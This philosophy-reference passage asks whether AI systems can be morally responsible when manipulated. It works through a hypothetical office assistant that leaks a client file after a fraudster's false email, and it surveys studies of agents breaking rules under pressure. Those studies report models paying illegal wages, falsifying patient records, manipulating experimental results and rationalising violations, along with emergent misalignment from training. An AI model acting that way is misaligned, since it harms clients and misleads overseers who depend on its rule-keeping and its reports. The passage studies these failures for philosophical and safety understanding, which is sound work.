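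*Morality and Cognitive Science*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that some philosophers think such findings have no bearing on ethics, because what people believe doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. Others think psychology can at least show that some moral judgements are unreliable. The second position seems right here. If people excuse the hungry workers because of a government plot that changed nothing about the workers' situation or motives, we have some reason to suspect a mistake, though Waller would deny that it is one. Blaming Bill more for wanting Frank dead is harder to call a mistake, since most theories of blame allow a person's motives to matter.

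Experiments can also weaken an argument that relies on intuition. Sripada points out that Pereboom and other incompatibilists appeal to our reactions to manipulated people, so it matters what causes those reactions. Incompatibilists could instead rely on general arguments against free will, but those apply equally to people who have not been manipulated, so the manipulation stories would add very little. An incompatibilist might object that untrained participants misunderstand these stories. Sripada replies that many participants did imagine an undamaged Bill, as incompatibilists ask, and that these participants tended to judge him free.

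None of the experiments described here separately tests how people judge a manipulated machine. In Murray and Lombrozo's first experiment, the second link in the chain was sometimes non-human, such as a robot or a startled dog. These non-human links got an average responsibility rating of 2.06 when a person deliberately set them off and 2.61 when something non-human did. Because the experimenters grouped robots with animals and inanimate objects, we can't tell from these ratings whether people would excuse a robot that someone had hacked or misled, or whether they would think a robot needs an excuse at all.

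## Whether a designed and trained system can be responsible at all

Suppose the law firm hands part of Dana's work to an AI office assistant. The assistant is a language model, a program that takes in and produces text, with access to the firm's email and files. Its instructions allow it to send a client's file outside the firm only after a partner has confirmed the request. A man who says he is a fraud investigator emails to ask for the file of the client who was rude to Dana, and falsely claims that a partner has already confirmed the request. The assistant could check the firm's records, but it sends the file without doing so.

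The case resembles the one in which Dana is deceived. The assistant has no grudge, but its developers trained it to deal with requests quickly and helpfully, and a more cautious assistant would have checked for the confirmation. So the release comes partly from the assistant's existing dispositions and partly from a stranger's lie. Before asking how far the lie reduces the assistant's blame, as we would for a person, we have to ask whether the assistant could deserve any blame at all.

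The assistant's behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. A language model uses a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, to calculate how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. Another program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in vast amounts of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly each time to make the right token more probable. Developers then train the model further, using signals such as examples of good answers and rewards or penalties for its own answers. If quick, helpful answers earn rewards, the model becomes more likely to give them.

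The parameters normally stay fixed once the model is in use, but its input can steer it. The firm's instructions and the stranger's email reach the assistant as parts of one long text, and both affect the probabilities. Training can make the assistant more likely to follow the firm than a stranger, but it doesn't guarantee this. An adversarial input is text or data that someone gives a learned system to make it act against its instructions or trained values. The false investigator's email is an adversarial input that works by lying. Others are strings of characters that look meaningless to people but make a forbidden answer more probable.

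### Consciousness, intentions and choice

Many philosophers think that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to blame. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms can't be accountable because they have no conscious experience. She calls them "moral zombies" and argues that they lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. The assistant might write about how much a leak would hurt the client, but on her view it would not understand why being hurt is bad.

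The common reply that compares the assistant to a company is not much help. People blame companies for polluting rivers, though nobody thinks a company feels anything, but a company has conscious members who can understand the harm on its behalf, and the assistant has none.

Gudmunsen (2023) defends another reply in *Artificial Moral Agency*. People are good at recognising moral agents although they can't observe anyone else's consciousness, so consciousness is probably not what they are looking for. Critics answer that we can reasonably assume other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. Gudmunsen then restricts his argument to non-humans, because we don't know which of them are conscious. This answers the first criticism but not obviously the second. If nobody can tell whether a language model is conscious, perhaps nobody can tell whether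 it is a moral agent either.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, relies more on intentionality, the property that makes a thought about something. If you see a dog in a yard and think "There is a dog in the yard", your thought is about the dog, and it means something to you. A thermometer's display of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the display is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls your thought's intentionality intrinsic and the display's derived. In outline, the argument is:

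1. Only an agent that can commit itself to an action, and answer for it, is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models are not morally responsible.

The third premise rests on how the models work. They learn which tokens tend to follow which, and Keshet thinks this gives them no access to what the words refer to. Models that also process images are only slightly better, because their output is still mostly text. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but they produce those steps by predicting tokens too.

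This description mostly fits the first stage of training. When developers later reward a model's own answers, they are no longer training it just to continue human writing. Even the first stage can produce more than a record of which words go together. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites research by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned internal representations of where places are and when events happened. These representations stayed much the same when the wording of the prompt changed. Representing the world accurately helps a system predict what people write about it, so training may produce such representations without developers intending it.

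Keshet can reply that a map has only derived intentionality, since it needs a reader. But the model itself uses its map to produce answers. The remaining doubt is whether the map means anything to the model, and it is hard to see what that would be other than some kind of awareness. If it is awareness, the objection about intentionality depends on the objection about consciousness.

Keshet also argues, surely rightly, that picking tokens at random is not choosing. If the assistant would have refused the same email in three runs out of ten, those refusals don't show that it could choose. But developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and that would hardly take away the assistant's freedom if it had any. Whether it chooses depends on what happens earlier, when it calculates the probabilities. Saying that it is only predicting tokens doesn't settle whether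 it chooses, just as saying that Dana's neurons are only firing doesn't show that she makes no choices.

List proposes that a system has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and has intentions that make the difference to what it does. To test whether a system meets these conditions, we should ask whether we need to assume that it does in order to explain its behaviour. Suppose the best explanation of the release is that the assistant had the goal of completing the request and represented the partner as having agreed, and that it would have kept the file without this representation. That would be evidence that the assistant passes the test. It would fail if an explanation in terms of its low-level algorithm always did better.

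The alternatives don't have to be likely. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values. Similarly, an assistant whose training made it extremely reluctant to release files might still have a choice about releasing them.

List aims to set out the test, not to show that any current system passes it. Passing would also not be enough for responsibility. Sally wants George dead, could spare him, and kills him because she intends to, so she passes easily. But psychologists changed her values overnight, and if that gives her an excuse, the assistant might have a similar one.

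### Excused by design

In debates about whether robots can be responsible, philosophers typically name a capacity that responsibility requires and robots lack, and engineers reply that the next generation of robots will have it. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this dispute by granting that robots could have such capacities. They imagine a robot with consciousness and emotions that can reflect on its values and keep the ones it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that this robot might still not be responsible because of how it acquired its capacities and values.

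Hakli and Mäkelä borrow this idea from Mele's treatment of brainwashed Beth. But Beth had values of her own before she was brainwashed, unlike a new robot. So they turn to a less familiar part of Mele's account, which says that a value is compelled if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange this herself. Mele imagines a devil who creates a being with permanent values. The being had no earlier capacities for the devil to bypass, but its values are still compelled. Ernie, whom a goddess designed as a zygote, differs from this being because he grew up in the ordinary way and could presumably have given up some of his values.

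Hakli and Mäkelä liken robots to the devil's creature. Even a robot that learns for itself needs some objective, or it would have no motivation to learn or act. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by rewards, the objective is a reward function, which scores what the robot does. Hakli and Mäkelä regard this function as a value that engineers installed and the robot can't shed, and they think it undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does as a result.

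They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to have doubts, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot that got bored with factory work and took up mathematics.

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument needs some adjustment to apply to the office assistant. Its developers used rewards to train it, but the reward function isn't part of the finished assistant, which receives no reward for answering an email. A pupil whose teacher gave marks for neatness may become neat, or good at looking neat when the teacher is watching, but in either case the marking scheme is not one of her values. Hakli and Mäkelä could say instead that the dispositions left by training are compelled, because the assistant can't change its own parameters.

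But people also have motives that they didn't choose and can't get rid of, such as hunger and the urge to protect a baby, and we don't usually think these motives excuse the actions they lead to. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that responsibility depends on the kind of process that formed the agent, and that engineering is the wrong kind. They then need to explain why engineering is worse than evolution. They can't appeal to the engineer's intentions, because they accept that a compelled value need not come from another agent.

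Companies raise a further difficulty because their founders design them too. Hakli and Mäkelä think it is unfair to hold a company responsible in its own right, since its members control it. Someone who wants to blame companies but not machines can argue that a company's members keep it from being bound by its design. A board can rewrite the company's policies because of values the founders never gave it, whereas a machine contains no people who could do this.

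On this second version of the argument, design excuses a machine only if the design is strong enough. If the designers set only broad aims, the machine might have enough freedom to be responsible. The office assistant's developers trained it to be helpful and careful in general, and never decided what it should do about fraud investigators. It isn't clear whether that counts as weak design, because a general tendency to be helpful dictates very few of the assistant's actions but influences nearly all of them.

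### Gudmunsen on designed agents

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories constrain the designers more tightly. He reaches this conclusion by examining philosophers' replies to stories about designed people, including Ernie. In his earlier thesis, which examines several of these replies closely, he thought that designed systems generally can't be responsible, although special kinds of design might produce exceptions.

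Frankfurt and Gary Watson give the hard-line reply that a designed agent is responsible if it has the right capacities now. Watson expects some designed agents to fall short, but only because their designers left something out. To meet Frankfurt's test, the assistant would need some attitude towards its own readiness to help strangers, and perhaps the ability to reject that readiness. This would be difficult to build, but on this view, being built would not prevent the assistant from being responsible.

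Fischer holds that designed agents can be responsible, but he doesn't extend this to manipulated adults. If neuroscientists take over an adult Plum's reasoning, he thinks the process that leads to the killing is no longer Plum's own. If they program Plum at the start of his life, there is no earlier process to override, and the one they create can be his. Mele expects compatibilists to say much the same about Ernie, which is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on Mele. On Fischer's view, developers could give a new system any values without ruling out its responsibility, but replacing the values of a system that was already an agent might excuse it for what it did next.

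A soft-line reply is that designed agents are not responsible because someone else is the source of what they do. In his thesis, Gudmunsen identifies the source by how dependably it is connected with the act, as Deery and Nahmias do, but with two changes.

The first change responds to a case by Hannah Tierney and David Glick, in which a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might be more reliably connected to the crash than his distraction, but he is still to blame. Gudmunsen therefore counts a source as an excuse only if it is another agent's action.

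Gudmunsen also drops Waller's requirement that the other agent intend the act. Suppose the goddess foresees that implanting Ernie's zygote will change his mother Mary's values and lead her to do something twenty years later. The goddess doesn't care whether Mary does it, but she still seems to have manipulated her. Gudmunsen's rule is that someone isn't responsible for an act if another agent's action is its causal source.

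Most people pass this test for most of what they do. Some of their habits and tastes may come from their parents, but much of the rest comes from their own decisions, their genes and chance. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth might not pass. Almost all artificial agents lack evolved motives that could compete with their designers' influence, so this reply constrains developers the most. Gudmunsen's preferred solution is to let artificial agents evolve. Few companies would want an office assistant made that way, since they would have much less control over how it handled their clients' files.

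The rule has the odd result that the assistant could be a better candidate for blame when it fails to do what its developers wanted than when it succeeds. Its developers trained it to be helpful and careful, which includes following the firm's instructions. Releasing the file broke those instructions, so the developers' decisions are probably not dependably connected with the release. The false investigator's decision may be, especially if he would have kept rewriting his email until it worked. But if he sent a single email and got lucky, the source of the release might be the assistant's own processing.

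None of these replies shows that any existing system is responsible. But together they make it hard to rule out responsibility merely because a system has a designer. Someone who agrees with Pereboom will still excuse designed agents, but only because they think no one is responsible.

### Blaming a system to change it

We might have reason to blame AI systems even if they don't deserve it. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) separate whether blaming a system makes sense from whether the system is blameworthy. They consider only systems that represent how things are, have goals and act on both. They don't think this is clearly enough for blameworthiness, because toddlers and many animals meet the same conditions. They argue that blame does several valuable things, and that if it would still do enough of them when directed at AI systems, we have some reason to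 blame those systems. Other considerations may outweigh that reason.

They do not include retribution among the valuable functions of blame, because they reject the idea that it is good for the guilty to suffer. They also doubt that blame could harm an AI system. A more promising function of blame is changing how its target behaves in future.

Whether it makes sense to blame the assistant depends on what blaming it involves. If Dana types an angry message, the assistant may be more careful for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters don't change, and it may treat the next false investigator the same way. Developers could make a lasting difference by using her complaint as a training signal. But they would then be treating the assistant as something to manage and train, an attitude that Strawson contrasts with resentment. Calling this blame instead of repair seems to add little.

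People who judge accountability by its effects also disagree about whether to extend it to AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold an AI accountable when it can do significant harm, or else an associated entity such as its owner. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) concludes that only humans should count as moral agents if the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve society. The first position is most plausible when there is no human left to hold accountable, as might happen if people came to trust a particular AI to settle their disputes and kept using it after its owner had gone. At the law firm there are still people to hold accountable, and blaming the assistant could distract from those who built it and gave it access to the files.

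Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, asks whether responsibility depends on objective facts about an agent or on something more subjective, such as other people's reactions. If it depends on reactions, an established practice of blaming AI systems might help make them responsible. If it depends on facts about the agent, the practice could be mistaken even if it is useful.

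Usefulness is also a poor guide to how much blame anyone deserves. Suppose two assistants leak the same file through the same carelessness, but developers could correct one in an afternoon and the other only after a year's work. Blaming the first would be more useful, but that doesn't make it more blameworthy.

### Upbringing or implantation

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument works only if training is more like what the psychologists did to Sally than like bringing up a child. In some ways it is, but the similarities depend on the part of training.

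Training is gradual, at least in the sense that each adjustment to the parameters is tiny, whereas Sally changed overnight. But slowness doesn't by itself make an influence harmless, since cults can take years to indoctrinate people. Time matters in childhood because a child uses it to compare what her parents say with what her friends say, find out what happens when she acts on what she hears, and sometimes argue back. A model isn't completely passive in training, because its own answers affect what it becomes, but in ordinary training it can't accept or reject an adjustment.

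Sally also had kind values that could have led her to resist the change if the psychologists had not bypassed them. A model's parameters start out more or less random, so its first training overrides no existing values. After that stage it can continue a text in the voice of a saint or a swindler, and neither voice seems to be its own character. Training it further to be a helpful assistant therefore seems more like forming a character than replacing one.

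Later retraining may be different. Suppose the assistant has refused for a year to give files to strangers, and a new owner retrains it to give them to anyone who sounds official. If the assistant had values before the retraining, its case is much closer to Sally's. So on Mele's view, how a developer influences a model may matter less than whether the model was already an agent at the time. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's earlier values can make retraining any harder.

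Trainers also seem to differ from parents in their aims. Good parents hope their child will eventually make up her own mind, while developers want a useful product. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski, whom Gudmunsen quotes, argues that it is manipulative to program artificial people to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans, because this leaves them with practically only one way to live. He may be right that the programmers would be wronging them, but the servants could still be responsible for what they did. The soldier in Hakli and Mäkelä's story may have raised his son purely to fight, but the son still seems responsible for at least some of the killing he later regretted. Natalie's case also suggests that aims matter little to responsibility, since the storm that changed her had no aims.

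Training looks most like implantation when we ask whether the agent can revise its values later. The soldier's son gave up his father's values as an adult. If a partner questions the assistant about the release, it may conclude that it should have checked. But its parameters stay the same, so it will handle the next email with the same dispositions unless somebody saves that conclusion for it or retrains it.

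This doesn't settle whether the assistant is responsible. We blame someone who dies the day after her first crime, even though she never gets to revise her values. But she had the ability to revise them, which the assistant mostly lacks. A system that could store its conclusions and act on them later would have more of this ability, although its developers would still decide what it could store.

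So Hakli and Mäkelä are probably right that the assistant isn't responsible for having the dispositions its training gave it. It is less clear that this excuses what the assistant does with them. Talbert would say it doesn't, as he does about Sally.

### Forming an agent and subverting one

The developers formed the assistant, and the false investigator then made use of it. Michael McKenna draws a related distinction between global manipulation, which changes so many of a person's values or beliefs that she makes decisions in a new way, and local manipulation, which determines what she does only in certain circumstances. Training is global manipulation, if it is manipulation at all, while the email is local manipulation.

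An excuse based on training would cover everything the assistant does. It would apply equally if the assistant had sent the file to a stranger who asked for it without lying. So it can't explain why the assistant might deserve less blame when someone deceives it. We can compare Dana, whom the impostor fooled, with a clerk who sent the file out of spite. To make a similar comparison for the assistant, we have to keep its training the same and change the email.

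Coates and Swenson find Marcia less responsible than another agent because of her depression, though no one manipulated her. Similarly, if poor training left one assistant able to recognise only the clumsiest lies, it would be less responsible than a better-trained assistant, assuming that both were agents. But to show that the lie in the email reduced an assistant's responsibility, they would have to compare how easily the same assistant could have kept the file with and without it.

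Training also need not matter on Kaiserman's account. If the assistant can act on reasons, Kaiserman would treat it like the deceived Dana, as fully responsible for the release unless its ignorance excuses it. A meaningless string of characters would be a cause of the release but not a reason for it, so it would reduce the assistant's share of responsibility. He would therefore treat deception and a meaningless string differently, even if both led the assistant to send the same file.

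Both accounts require training to have produced something that an input can subvert. If the assistant normally withholds files because it treats the clients' privacy as a reason to, a stranger whose email gets it to release one has turned it against a value of its own. But perhaps the assistant was only continuing a text in which assistants withhold files, and the email changed the text to one in which they release them. In that case the email didn't subvert anything, and the assistant has no blame that the manipulation could reduce.

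## How far language models respond to reasons after training and under pressure

Nobody has shown that a language model is an agent, but we can still test how reliably it responds to reasons, which is what matters on Coates and Swenson's difficulty view. The law firm's assistant should withhold the client's file if it learns that no partner has confirmed the request, and it shouldn't change its decision because of an irrelevant fact such as the weather. If pressure makes it harder for the assistant to act on reasons, we would expect it to respond to them less often.

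### Changes that shouldn't matter

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how easily a model's moral judgements change. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided who was at fault. The researchers then altered the posts and counted how often the verdict changed.

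| Type of change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | A different time of day | 7.5% |
| Point of view | The same events told in the third person | 24.3% |
| Persuasion | The narrator adds that his friends took his side | 10.8% |

A model that responded only to reasons would ignore the surface and point-of-view changes, because neither alters the conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that the persuasion changes can be relevant to the judgment. If the narrator admits that he has reacted this way before, a reader learns something about him and may reasonably blame him more.

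The surface changes had no clear effect. Their 7.5% rate could be chance, because the models contradicted themselves in 4% to 13% of cases even when the post stayed the same. Chance can't explain the 24.3% rate for changes in point of view. Those rewrites also removed the forum's slang, so the models may have been reacting partly to that, but judgments about who was at fault shouldn't depend on slang either.

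Most of the instability was in borderline cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. In one post, a man had questioned whether his girlfriend should drink Earl Grey, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When he ended the post by saying he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him. A thoughtful person might also waver over this case, but probably not because the man said he had done nothing wrong.

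In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story before moral questions. They took the idea from experiments suggesting that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant story lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by over 30% on average.

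Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability, so much of the drop came from adding irrelevant text of any kind. Even in the worst-affected model, an unpleasant story lowered the probability by an average of little more than 10% compared with a neutral one. GPT-4.1 often showed no significant effect, and the other three models had only three or four billion parameters. The result therefore provides little evidence about the larger models that a law firm would be likely to use.

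On the difficulty view, sensitivity to irrelevant text matters because receptivity to reasons requires an intelligible pattern of responses. Llama's responses are a little like Eric's puzzling reaction to ticket prices. But if the experiments on people are right, irrelevant details affect our responses too, and we wouldn't excuse a driver for ignoring an injured man just because the street smelled of rubbish. An agent that is moderately sensitive to distractors can probably still bear a good deal of responsibility.

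### Training on bad conduct

A story at the top of a prompt affects only one conversation, but further training can change what a model does in all of them, sometimes in ways its trainers didn't intend. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad conduct starts to behave badly in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives the example of models that learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports can have the same effect.

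Any good values a model had before such training evidently didn't prevent the damage from spreading beyond the subject of the training examples. On the difficulty view, the model's reduced sensitivity to moral reasons would lower its blame, as Sally's does hers, because the model had no say in which examples it learned from.

Developers can limit the spread through inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction that asks for the bad conduct, train on the same bad examples, and remove the instruction before anyone uses the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, telling models during training that they were malicious substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three settings, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training does less to make the model worse in general.

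The protection is incomplete. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without the instruction. A different instruction reduced the rate to 2%, but the rate rose to 13% when the experimenters put certain other prompts before the questions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* helps to explain this. The prompts that revived the misalignment most strongly put the model into internal states close to those produced by the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method at an earlier stage of training, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on subjects like those in the later harmful training and from 41% to 17% on others.

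Inoculation looks rather like an excuse, though this is an interpretation, since none of these experiments was about excuses. An actor who insults someone on stage because the script requires it shows no contempt for her, so she has no reason to resent him. Many of the excuses that Strawson lists work this way, by breaking the usual connection between an injury and ill will. Without the training instruction, a bad answer pushes the model towards bad conduct in general. The instruction seems to break this connection, because an obedient model would then have written the same answer.

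Inoculation resembles an excuse but is closer to a precaution. An excuse changes what we should conclude about someone without changing her, whereas inoculation changes the model. A bare request is also a poor excuse. If the caller had simply asked Dana to be malicious and she had sent the file, she would be about as much to blame as if he had never called. Inoculated models behave roughly like an actor who insults people whenever a room reminds him of the theatre, and we would worry about such an actor. Inoculation confines a bad disposition to certain situations, and if a user later creates one, we still have to ask how hard it was for the model to act well.

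Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that rewarding moral behaviour during training made Gemma-2 models, and possibly a Llama-3.1 model, more resistant to attempts to make them act badly, though not fully resistant.

### Deadlines and impossible targets

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800 and delivered in two. When the instructions plainly said that state regulation required certified suppliers, nearly all the models could act on the rule. Ten chose a certified supplier every time, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of runs.

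They complied much less reliably when the instructions only mentioned that the state had enacted such a regulation, and added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. GPT-OSS-120B still complied in at least 84% of runs. When an employee then said that the order was urgent, compliance fell to 9% for GPT-OSS, 8% for Mistral Small 3.2 and 0% for the other ten. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever users asked raised compliance back to 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and to 45% for GPT-OSS, but DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 0%.

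The deadline also changed the reasons, so this result may exaggerate the loss of responsiveness. A supplier who needs a week is a worse choice when the order is urgent, just as keeping the file is a worse choice for Dana when she will lose her job for it. The neutral wording also left some doubt about whether the certificate was compulsory. A human buyer who broke the rule in these circumstances would have done wrong, but not necessarily because he found it hard to respond to reasons. Okamoto and colleagues found some evidence that responding wasn't very hard for the models, which often switched from an uncertified supplier to a certified one when a user merely asked them to double-check. In this respect, the models resemble Coates and Swenson's lazy Thomas more than their depressed Marcia.

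Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, ran each simulation twice to separate the effect of pressure from the difficulty of the task. Eight models made business decisions over 30 periods, with memory of earlier periods. Their performance target got harder every ten periods in one version and stayed the same in the other. With the fixed target, no model broke the rules on wages or investments in any period.

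In the wage simulation, the final target was a labour cost of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 always paid the legal minimum and missed the target. Qwen3-Max paid an illegal wage in every period of the last phase. In the investment simulation, once no lawful trade could reach the target, GPT-5.4 broke the limit on risky holdings in every remaining period. Because GPT-5.4 resisted one impossible target but not the other, we can't assign a model a single degree of resistance to pressure. The difficulty view doesn't need one, because it concerns how hard it was to do the right thing on a particular occasion.

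### Seeing that an act is wrong and doing it anyway

Models might break rules under pressure because they don't notice a reason to follow them, or because they notice it and don't act on it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two causes in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave twelve models 40 tasks in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule was the easiest way to reach a target. In one task, an assistant had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Minimax-M2.7 rewrote the medical records of 25 patients who did not.

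Each model did each task twice, once when ordered to reach the target and once when given only an incentive. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 committed them in 21.2% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Newer models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.1 committed them in only 6.3% of runs on the same tasks.

The researchers later gave each model a record of its own violations and asked it to rate them. Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 as unethical. Like Andrew Solomon struggling to take a shower, the models seem receptive to reasons but not very reactive to them.

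That conclusion goes a little too far. The models had a target to reach while working and were asked about ethics afterwards. Someone who sees her mistake as soon as a colleague asks about it may not have noticed it at the time. The ratings do show that the models needed very little help to recognise the violations.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) suggests that recognizing the problem might not have changed what the models did. Jiang and Tang gave models tasks that conflicted with strict rules, such as getting a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. GPT-4o's score for keeping the rules fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure. When it had to check its plan for violations before acting, the score still fell, from 0.709 to 0.529. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants did better when asked to double-check,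 but they had already answered, and the user's question may have suggested that the answer was wrong. GPT-4o also reached the user's goal more often under high pressure, so the pressure hadn't simply made it incompetent.

### A ratio for models under pressure

Kaiserman's ratio compares distances to possible worlds, which nobody can measure. With a language model, we can instead run the same situation many times and count the results. The following adaptation is this reference's own, and the figures are invented:

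responsiveness ratio = how often a sufficient reason changes the decision under pressure ÷ how often it does so without pressure

Suppose the office assistant always sends the file when the firm's records show that a partner confirmed the request. Testers then remove the confirmation from the records, change nothing else, and run the situation 100 times. The assistant withholds the file in 90 runs. When they repeat the test with a series of nagging emails from the man who wants the file, the assistant withholds it in only 45. The ratio of withholding under pressure to withholding without it is 45 ÷ 90, or 0.5.

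The division separates what pressure does to the assistant from what training had already done. Here are three assistants, each of which sends the file whenever a partner has confirmed the request:

| Assistant | Withholds without pressure | Withholds under pressure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Second | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.9 |
| Third | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1 |

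The first two assistants are equally unreliable under pressure. But the nagging accounts for most of the first assistant's failures and hardly any of the second's, so the caller's pressure is much of an excuse only for the first. The third gets a perfect ratio because it barely responded to the missing confirmation even without nagging. We therefore need to report the rate without pressure alongside the ratio. We also need the runs in which a partner did confirm, because an assistant that withheld every file would otherwise look perfectly responsive.

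A similar measure from Ling and colleagues divides a model's compliance rate under a rising target by its rate under a fixed one. GPT-5.4 scored 1 for wages and 0.333 for investments. The investment score is an average over three equal phases. GPT-5.4 complied throughout the first phase, before the target rose, and never complied in the other two. A shorter first phase would have lowered the score without any change in how the model behaved once the target rose. Calculating a separate ratio for each level of pressure would be better.

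The kind of pressure also matters. Nagging gives the assistant no good reason to release the file, so a drop in the ratio suggests that acting on the reason to withhold it has become harder. If the email threatened to harm another client, the same drop might show that the assistant was responding to a new reason. That reason could still reduce the assistant's blame, but it would do so by making the release less wrong, as the threat to Dana's job does.

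Even with the right kind of pressure, the ratio is imprecise. Chance variation over 100 runs would make any value from about 0.4 to 0.63 plausible in the first case. A ratio of 0.5 also doesn't mean that the assistant is half as responsible, because we have no rule for converting frequencies into amounts of blame. At most we could say that the nagging made a large difference to one assistant and a small difference to another.

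### Whether the reason made the difference

The assistant might withhold the file when the confirmation is missing because certain words in the records make a refusal more likely, and not because it responds to what the missing confirmation means. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested models that could finish a task with either a safe tool or a harmful one that their instructions warned them against. o4-mini's score for choosing the harmful tool was 15.8% when the tool had a dangerous-sounding name and 59.3% when it had a harmless-sounding one, though the tool did the same thing and the warning described the same consequences in both cases. The model seems to have relied more on the name than on the reason for avoiding the tool.

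Li and colleagues found a similar contrast between two tasks in which a model had to check experimental results and report on them. Models manipulated the results or committed another serious violation in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. The tasks weren't identical, but it is hard to think of a reason for honesty that applies so much more strongly to grants.

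Testers could improve the ratio by stating the same fact in many different ways and checking that the decision stays the same. They could also alter what the wording implies while barely changing it, and check that the decision changes accordingly. An assistant that passed both tests would be much more likely to be responding to the partner's lack of consent. On Kaiserman's account, we would need to know this before calling the assistant responsible at all.

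### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

The reasoning the assistant wrote might show why it released the file. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations by their purchasing assistants and found that the written reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of them. The assistants often acknowledged the rule and then explained why the order should go ahead anyway. If that reasoning is faithful, meaning it describes what led to the decision, most of the violations were more like a clerk knowingly breaking a rule than like the deceived Dana.

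But a model can mention a rule just because the rule is in its instructions. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main experiment, the models gave their verdict before their explanation. Models produce text in order, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict. When the researchers asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts changed. But 22.5% also changed when they moved the same instructions to another part of the prompt, so the first result doesn't show that the reasoning made a difference.

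Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering weren't much steadier. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. When the reasoning showed signs of checking under all three versions of the instructions, the verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it showed none. The checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since harder cases would produce more checking and more disagreement.

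Jiang and Tang believe that stronger models are better at inventing justifications. On their scale of rationalisation from 0 to 5, GPT-4o scored 4.6 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 1.6. However, GPT-4o did the scoring, including for its own reasoning, and an articulate account of breaking a rule may look more like rationalisation than a clumsy one.

People rationalise too. Dana told herself that the client had it coming, but she was mainly tired of the calls. She lived through that decision, though, and we can compare her account of it with how she has treated this client for years. With the assistant, we may have only the text it produced on that occasion.

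### One agent or a hundred

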